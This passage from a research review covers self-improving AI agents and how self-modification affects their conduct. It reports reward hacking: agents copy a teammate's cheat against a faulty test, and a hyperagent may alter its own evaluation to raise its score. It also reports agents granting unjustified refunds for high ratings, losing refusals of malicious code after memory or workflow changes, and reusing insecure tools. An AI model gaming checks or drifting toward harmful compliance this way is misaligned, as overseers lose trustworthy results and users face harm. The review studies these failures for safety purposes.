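Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the meta agent had become better at improving things in general. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them the new job of producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it make 50 attempts, and measured how far the best resulting task agent had improved. The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of zero, while the experienced ones achieved a large improvement. In a further test, they attributed nearly all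 of that improvement to the meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. The experienced meta agents had added, among other things, a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions.

This is better evidence that a system has become better at improving itself than a rising benchmark score, because it measures the improver separately from what it produces. Other systems have given less clear results on tests of this kind. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes STOP, whose rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another case, an improver that a system had discovered ended at 0.780, compared with 0.782 for one that people had designed.

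Most of the new agents that a hyperagent produces also perform poorly. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) re-ran the system on coding for 40 generations, and in the median run only 5% of the new agents solved at least four of ten preliminary tasks. The paper adds a component that predicts the effect of a change before the system makes it, which raised the share to 45%.

### What each system leaves fixed

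| System | What the agent can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its tools, prompts and workflow | model weights, the request step, choice of parents, benchmark |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | its tools, prompts and workflow | model weights, rules of the search, benchmark |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | all of the above code, and the code that decides on edits | model weights, choice of parents, tasks, scoring |

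Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents edit how parents are chosen, but describe those results as preliminary. They say a fully self-referential system could also change its own evaluation. That would remove the only fixed standard for judging whether it was improving, and agent 114's behavior suggests that the system might change the evaluation just to raise its score. They also say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, in which each gain makes the next one come faster.

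A fixed benchmark also has a drawback, because a long search can adapt an agent to the quirks of the test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises this concern and investigates whether coding agents can decide which changes to keep without testing each candidate on tasks. Such an agent has no benchmark score to exploit, but the quality of its decisions depends on how well it judges its own code.

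None of the three systems changes the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers hoped that later versions would rewrite the scripts that train the model, but they left this out because training a large model takes a lot of computing power and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

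## Models that train themselves or edit their own weights

Researchers have used small models to study what happens when a system changes its own weights, because these models take little compute to train.

### How a weight change differs from a note

A note or a tool affects only the tasks for which the scaffold loads it. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training that improves how it solves equations can also change how it answers customers. The advantage is that what the model learns is available in every task, with no extra text to read and no risk that the scaffold retrieves the wrong note.

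Most training uses gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some examples and works out, for each weight, how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η∇L

L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. After thousands of steps, billions of weights have each changed slightly. Engineers can list these changes, but no single change corresponds to a lesson such as "offer refunds more often". They have to run the new model to find out what it learned, and they find out only about what they test.

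Engineers can easily undo a weight change if they kept a copy of the old weights, but restoring that copy also removes everything the model has learned since. If the model recorded what it learned in a file of notes instead, the engineers could delete one bad note and keep the rest.

### Absolute Zero

AlphaGo Zero could produce its own training games because the rules of Go determine who has won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a code executor, which runs a program and returns its output, as a similar check on reasoning. The same model invents the coding tasks and solves them.

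Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up what is left, so that the input [3, 3, 5] gives 8. The model practises three kinds of task:

- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input. Here [8] would be as good an answer as [3, 3, 5], because the executor checks only that the program returns 8.
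- In induction, it gets a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes the program. The executor tests the program on pairs the model has not seen, so listing the known answers doesn't work.

As the proposer, the model receives a few earlier tasks and writes one that is supposed to differ from them. The executor runs the proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses packages that could interfere with the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the executor's output becomes the correct answer, so no person has to supply one. The whole collection of tasks grew from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

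As the solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts at the task that succeed:

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1; otherwise r = 1 − s

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds in four, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5. If it succeeds once, the proposer gets 0.875. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never completes, since the solver can't learn much from it. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely completes, including some that it solved once by luck, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

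Before each update, the training program subtracts from each reward the average for the same role and kind of task, then divides the result by the standard deviation. A reward that is high for a proposer may be ordinary for a solver, so without this step the two roles would be hard to train together. Gradient descent then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The model chooses its own exercises, but it can't change the executor or the reward formula.

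The main experiments started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The table compares the best result with those of models from the same family that learned reasoning from problems people had collected. The figures are average scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Human problems in this training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
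| Coder version, before | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder version, after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000, coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000, both | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The model trained only on code, yet it gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding. Models that trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Here, changing the model's weights improved its performance on tasks far from its training. Models trained on human mathematics problems still did better at mathematics than this model.

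"Zero data" applies only to this stage of training, because Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The results depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen gained 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, from a different model family, has eight billion weights and gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human problems.

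Without being asked to, the model often wrote a step-by-step plan in comments before writing the code for a program. The Llama version also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, which they called an "uh-oh moment". The executor could not discourage this because it checks only answers, not the reasoning behind them. Shao and colleagues later measured a decline in the safety of Absolute Zero models.

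### SEAL, which writes its own training material

Absolute Zero's model chooses its exercises, but engineers decide how the training turns them into new weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model make some of those decisions in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their system, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit" containing training data and, for some tasks, settings such as the step size. They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the new version is easier to learn.

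In one SEAL experiment, the model had to absorb a passage and later answer questions about it from memory. In an inner loop, the model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from it. Gradient descent trains a copy of the model on this list, and the copy then answers the questions without seeing the passage. In an outer loop, SEAL compares several self-edits for the same passage and trains the model to write more like the one whose copy did best. After two rounds, each with five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the model was better at writing self-edits it could learn from.

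The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. In one setting it trained on a single passage at a time, and in the other on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
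| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A small model learned to write its own study material, which was about as good as GPT-4.1's for one passage and better for 200. Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, so the form of the material mattered a great deal.

SEAL also tested its method on grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning that requires working out a rule from a few examples. Each self-edit specified how to create more examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the existing ones, and how to run the training. On eight new puzzles, 29 of 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them.

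The serious problem is forgetting. When SEAL learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Each update changed weights that the model also relied on for earlier passages, and the objective didn't reward it for keeping what it knew. An agent that keeps notes avoids this problem because adding a note doesn't change the old ones. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising edits that make earlier answers worse, or limiting edits to changes that interfere less with past learning, but they tested neither.

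The outer loop is also slow. Judging one self-edit means training and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 self-edits in each round would take two to three hours if they ran one at a time. Each passage also needs a set of questions. The model could write them, but it would then be preparing for a test it had written itself.

In principle, a self-edit could be any program for changing the model. SEAL's self-edits supply only data and settings to a fixed update procedure, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, and gradient descent still computes the change to each weight.

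### A model that edits its weights directly

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used no gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to a copy of its own weights and asked it to edit them to get better at mathematics. Other researchers had already used a powerful model to edit a much smaller one, but here the model edited a copy of itself.

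The model works for a few hours on a single graphics processor. It can write Python code that reads and replaces weights, and it can request up to 20 runs of the copy, either to answer practice problems or to record the numbers the copy computes along the way. The Python environment blocks any code that calculates gradients.

In one session, the model arrived at an edit by starting with its results on 256 practice problems, where each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens. About 80% of the answers reached this limit before finishing, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it was failing to end its answers.

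It then looked for a difference between finished and unfinished answers in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its 64 layers computes for every token. The difference was largest in the late layers, so it edited those first. Tests showed that this made things worse. It moved to layer 8, averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and took the direction u that leads from the first average to the second. Its edit was

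W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

W is a grid of weights through which a layer passes on its results. The model edited two such grids,
making the uuᵀW part of each 5% weaker. That part pushes the results along u, towards the pattern of an unfinished answer.

An edit is tested by running the original and edited copies on the same problems with the same random seeds. The model then receives the difference in accuracy and the margin of error. The copy with the layer 8 edit scored higher in all three tests, so the model submitted the edit. Fan and colleagues then tried it on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a statistically significant but very small gain.

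### Eight sessions

For the next sessions, Fan and colleagues let the model compare up to four edits in one run and added a final check. They tested its chosen edit on 256 practice problems that the model had not been able to see or use, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In three of the first eight sessions (3, 4 and 7) it found nothing worth keeping. These are the other five:

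| Session | Edit | Gain in final check (points) | Gain on 490 new problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 3 to the time-step bias in seven layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | reverses and strengthens one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | changes the decay rate in one layer | 0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | changes the decay rate in nine layers | 0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | adds 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

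Session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The time-step bias helps set how quickly a layer's running summary of earlier text fades. In the model's explanation, faster fading kept long chains of reasoning from getting stuck.

Each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the accuracy of the model in use rose from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3%, then 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2, although Fan and colleagues present the results as a model that keeps getting better. The three edits happened to come in rising order, which three unrelated results would do one time in six. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in their September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that existing studies did not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The eight sessions don't change that, because nobody has yet run a session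 on a model that had already edited itself.

The final check was also a poor guide to which edit was best. It showed the same gain for sessions 1 and 8, though one edit actually gained half a point and the other 6.6 points. Anyone choosing by the check would have kept session 2's edit. One possible reason is that the check used the shorter token limit.

The gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Session 8's edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, while about 86% of finished answers were correct both before and after. That is still useful, but allowing longer answers might have produced some of the same gain.

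Session 8's edit is one of the few weight changes that a person can read in full, since it adds 0.5 to one group of numbers, but reading it reveals little about its effects. Session 1 raised the same kind of number by more, in fewer layers, and achieved almost nothing. Fan and colleagues tested the model's edits of its own weights only on mathematics problems, so nobody knows how session 8 affected the model's writing, medical knowledge or willingness to refuse harmful requests. They recommend that a person confirm each new version after tests of both safety and ability.

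### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail because the model is bad at editing or because no simple edit would help. To tell these causes apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one grid of weights in layer 30 with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the original weights. Those rows hold about one in 200,000 of the model's weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems and scored 7.3% on six image benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

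The undamaged model repaired the copy, starting only from the information that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It first edited the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each grid it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid and at most about 162 in the others. The model capped the weights in the damaged grid at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other grids on the assumption that the damage was widespread.

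The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its image score rose to 70.2%, although the model had tested the repair only on text. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged grid, the copy solved 55.0% of the mathematics problems. So the model had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing undamaged grids.

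The copy recovered even though its repaired rows of weights did not resemble the originals, so removing the extreme values was enough. The model could have cheated by opening the original weights, since file access was not blocked in this session, but Fan and colleagues checked the code it had run and found that it had not tried.

### What smaller models did

Fan and colleagues gave the same task and tools to three smaller models of the same family. The 2B model made no edits. Nine out of ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model added random noise to its weights. Its edited copy solved nothing in 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.

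The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect whether an edit made it fail problems it had previously solved. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. None of the three models could repair a damaged copy of itself.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The pattern is plausible, since the 27B model was the only one that designed informative tests and acted on the results. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights and one repair. The comparison is also slightly uneven. The 27B model withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. It succeeded on its own weights only in sessions with a lower limit, which made tests quicker and allowed more of them, and the smaller models had no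 such sessions.

### Models that help to build their successors

In these experiments a model changes its own weights, whereas AI companies mainly use their models to help staff build the next one, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude also produced the ratings behind the estimate, so an outside assessment is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified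 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but that its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

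## Experiments on how self-improvement changes an agent's conduct

Most experiments so far have measured how well a system did its work, such as how many bugs it fixed or problems it solved. An agent can improve on those scores while becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests or to act against the people it works for. To detect this, researchers have to test its conduct separately, before and after it learns.

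In September 2025, Shao and colleagues tested how changes to an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights affect its conduct. They call self-improvement that drifts into unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". For many of their tests, they report both a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, and an attack success rate, which is the share that it carries out. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an agent can try to comply and produce something useless.

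### The service agent that learned to give refunds

In one experiment, the model Qwen2.5-72B played both a customer and a customer-service agent. Each round had three steps:

1. The customer described a problem with a purchase or asked about a company policy. Its instructions did not allow it to ask outright for a refund.
2. The scaffold showed the service agent the request, some past successes and failures, and how often each kind of action had succeeded. The agent chose an action, such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and wrote a reply.
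3. An evaluator playing the customer rated the reply, and the scaffold saved the rating in the agent's memory.

The agent started with an empty memory and went through 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests and counted its unsafe responses. A response counted as unsafe if the agent's memory had led it to make a decision without good reason.

The agent's conduct was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

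The success rates in step 2 may explain how one refund could matter so much, even though nobody attacked the agent or altered its memory. Suppose the agent had given 40 explanations, 30 of which earned high ratings, and only one refund, which also earned a high rating. Its memory would show a success rate of 75% for explanations and 100% for refunds. The delivery robot's α limited how far one trip could move an estimate, but a percentage based on a single case has no such limit.

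The timing appears to come from a single run, and with ten test requests, each unsafe response counts for ten percentage points. It is also unclear what earned a high rating in the refund test. Shao and colleagues print the evaluator instructions from a sales test, in which the customer gives a high score only if the salesperson lies about a drone. If the evaluator in the refund test had similarly lopsided instructions, the result is weaker evidence of what real customers would teach an agent.

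To compare more models, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. The seven models gave no unsafe answers without the memories, but an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe with them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

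These cases show that a few misleading memories can override a model's usual judgement, but not how often an agent would collect such memories by itself. The customer-service prompt defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that sought high scores was partly following its instructions.

### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

In another test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software bugs over three rounds and saved its learned strategies to memory. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the memory but 54.4% with it, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, it neither refused nor fully succeeded.

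The agent had learned only from fixing bugs, so this result is more worrying than the hand-written cases. But the memory came with extra instructions allowing the agent to use strategies from earlier successful tasks. The test didn't compare the memory with other text of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of a longer prompt that encouraged the agent to proceed with the task.

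Changing the workflow had a similar effect. AFlow, which searches for better workflows, started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming exercises, the best workflow produced three answers independently, then chose among them in a further step. On the same 160 malicious requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

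The new workflow generates several answers, a common way to improve code, and then chooses one. The choosing step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which worked against refusals because they contain little detail. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole drop in refusals. If each of the three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how refusals can disappear from a system whose workflow looks harmless and whose model is exactly as cautious as before.

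### Saved tools with security flaws

Shao and colleagues tested how safely agents make and reuse tools by giving them 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was routine, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second needed a security check that the first did not. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the saved tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

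In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. It had worked correctly on the first job, so it would have passed a test at that point.

Shao and colleagues don't report how often the same models make security mistakes when they write new code for every task, so the 65.5% figure is hard to interpret. In their instructions, they also promised the models a reward for creating helpful tools and an imaginary million dollars for solving the task, but gave no similar encouragement to check for security problems.

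They also tested whether agents would turn outside code into tools. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. This shows a weakness in one way of acquiring tools, but it doesn't show that experience made the agents worse.

### Gradual decline during self-training

To study changes to the weights, the researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. They tested several Absolute Zero models, which set themselves coding exercises, and a model trained to plan in environments that a language model had invented. All of them became less safe, although their training material contained nothing explicitly harmful.

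In two further Absolute Zero runs, the researchers measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the service agent. The gradual decline is easier to miss because no single step or event in the log explains it.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by setting itself harder and harder tasks. After this self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

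Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training, which developers usually add late, is shallow and easily lost. That fits the results for SEAL, the model that wrote its own study material and forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Absolute Zero rewards correct answers to coding tasks, so its score would not prevent a model from losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### What simple remedies recovered

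As a remedy for memory, the researchers added one instruction telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently based on the current situation. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the choosing step.

| Test | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written memories | unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
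| Coding agent's own memory | refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Optimised workflow | refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each remedy recovered less than a third of what had been lost. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model did little better, raising its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The researchers suggest, but did not test, scanning each newly saved tool for flaws and checking it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting.

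A reminder worked much better for outside code. When the instructions told agents to judge whether a project was safe before using it, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. Both models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unprompted. These figures don't show how many safe projects the reminder would also have led the agents to reject.

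### The same tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), which appears to come from the same laboratory, repeats the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from four of them, first without the misleading memories and then with them. Each area seems to have had ten cases, so each case accounts for ten percentage points.

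| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The problem also occurred in models outside the original study. In customer service, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any area, which shows that a model can read the same memories without following them.

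The sales figures are less convincing. Ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in sales without memories, at rates of 40% to 80%. The original study had found no unsafe answers without memories in any area. Either the cases or the judging changed, or the newer models behave worse in sales even without memories.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed well elsewhere but poorly with tools, reusing a saved tool unsafely in 40% of cases and accepting 86% of the malicious projects. Across all 11 models, unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56%. These rates are lower than in the original study, but this time the researchers counted only cases in which the agent reused a saved tool. By that definition, an agent without saved tools always scores zero, so the reported rise from zero does not show whether saving tools made the agents less secure.

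Reminders again had mixed results. A warning about outside code cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95.0% to 2.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86.2% to 3.1%, but Kimi K2's only from 88.2% to 86.8%. The remedy for memory cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to 0% in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. Developers therefore can't assume that a reminder tested on one model or kind of work will protect another.

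Another experiment in the same report found no decline. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit the file that sets out their basic character and rules. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four resisted the attacks at least slightly better than with the original file. The attack success rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The improvement probably came from what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts were about safety. What an agent learns from seems to affect its conduct more than the ability to change itself does.

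### Learning only from harmless tasks

The hand-written memories pointed towards bad decisions, and agents unsurprisingly made some. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory came only from harmless tasks. They used Agent Workflow Memory, which here took its routines from a fixed set of earlier tasks, and ReasoningBank, which kept adding notes as it worked.

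They tested seven models on two sets of harmful web requests and one set of hazardous household tasks for a simulated robot. With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons. It rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for web agents, by about 2 to 7 points on the other web test, and by about 3 to 12 points on the household tasks. These changes are much smaller than those Shao and colleagues reported, but they are more consistent, and they came from memories that nobody had designed to mislead.

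A longer prompt can by itself make a model less careful. To rule this out, the researchers removed the notes and had GPT-4o repeat and elaborate on the agent's standing instructions, without adding any experience, until the prompt was as long as before. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART, this time with ReasoningBank.

| Model | No notes | Equally long text, no notes | With notes |
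|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 38% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 49% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 41% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 68% | 79% |

The length of the notes explains little of the rise. For GPT-4o, the notes led to 14 more successful attacks per 100, while padding led to only one more. In the household test, padding accounted for about a third of GPT-4o's rise, and two of the other models did better with padding than with no notes. The test of the coding agent lacked this comparison. The results suggest that the content of the lessons matters, but they don't show which part of it causes the harm.

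### A bias towards acting

Zhao and colleagues then had three people read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most fell into two groups. In the first, the agent used a note about an action that is usually harmless but was dangerous in the new setting. For example, the household robot relied on a note about finding and switching on key items, such as lights, to carry out a request that created a fire hazard. In the second, the note contained only general advice, such as to follow a sequence of steps, and the agent applied it to a task it should have declined.

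Notes like these come from completed tasks, so nearly all of them are about how to get something done, and they contain few examples of stopping. A prompt full of advice on finishing tasks makes the agent more likely to finish the next one, even if it has learned nothing harmful.

In a third group of cases, the notes only helped the agent format its output correctly. Without them, the agent had tried to comply but made a formatting error, and the test counted the failure as safe. This group made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART but 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the household test. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore comes from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious. The harm is the same either way, but a reminder to be careful would address only the loss of caution.

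Showing the agent more notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. ReasoningBank had reported that agents also did worse on ordinary work with notes from four earlier tasks than with notes from one. On this evidence, retrieving fewer notes would be an easy way to improve both safety and performance.

### When the memory contains refusals

An agent in use will also receive some harmful requests, and its memory will record how it responded. Zhao and colleagues added 50 such requests to the harmless tasks and controlled what the agent remembered. When it stored only cases in which it had complied, the success rate of attacks on it kept rising. When it stored refusals, alone or mixed with cases of compliance, the rate rose much less.

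The stored refusals also made agents turn down harmless tasks, so their success rate on ordinary work fell. The same pattern appeared with all four models. The agents seem to have copied whichever response was more common in their notes, acting or refusing, without learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who adds refusals to an agent's memory therefore has to balance the risk of carrying out harmful requests against the risk of refusing harmless ones. The better mix of stored examples depends on how many harmful requests the agent will receive.

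### Whether the decline continues

In these experiments, most of the decline in safety came early. With ReasoningBank, attack success rates rose in the first stages of learning and then levelled off above where they started. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate rose only from about 52% to just over 55%, though Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading memories and asked three rounds of related questions, saving each answer to memory. The rate of unsafe responses was high from the first round and did not clearly rise in later rounds unless a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. By the third round, about 88% of responses were unsafe with this biased feedback and about 80% without it.

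Some of the apparent worsening was unrelated to memory. In the tool-use part of the test, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate without memory rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, and with memory it also ended at 89.2%. The later tasks were apparently harder to handle safely, and the misleading memories made no overall difference in this part. In the question-and-answer part, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round unsafe rate from 27.3% to 67.0%.

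Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, that researchers cannot rely on a rising line on a graph alone and have to trace individual changes to tell a lasting effect from repeated exposure to the same problem.

Xie and colleagues also let agents correct misleading memories before answering. In the question-and-answer part, where agents could also search the web, this cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate from 67.0% to 19.0%, while a safety reminder cut it to 46.0%. Correcting a false note probably works better than a general warning because the agent no longer has to resist the note each time it appears. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a check that runs before a change to memory takes effect. The check's better settings kept harmful updates to between 2.5% and 4.5%, while agents still gained roughly 9% to 12%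 from learning. Each proposed update needed about 20 to 40 calls to a checking program, so an agent that learns from every task would have to make these calls many times a day.

### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

When agents share a memory, one agent's shortcut can spread to all the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The shared record of the team's work changed while the models' weights stayed fixed.

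Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or cheat. The shared record showed teammates' code, usually labelled with whether the automatic check had accepted it.

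In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

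Labelling the code as accepted had a large effect on copying. When Vaid kept the code the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Some agents cheated without seeing any example. When the instructions to agents working alone mentioned that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members with an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions, 4 of 68 did. The acceptance works much like the high rating for the refund, in that a flawed check approves something the rules don't allow and the agent treats the approval as permission.

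Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test, so catching it may do little good if it stays in the record.

An early warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating. When the warning appeared in the team chat next to an unlabelled cheat, 18 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

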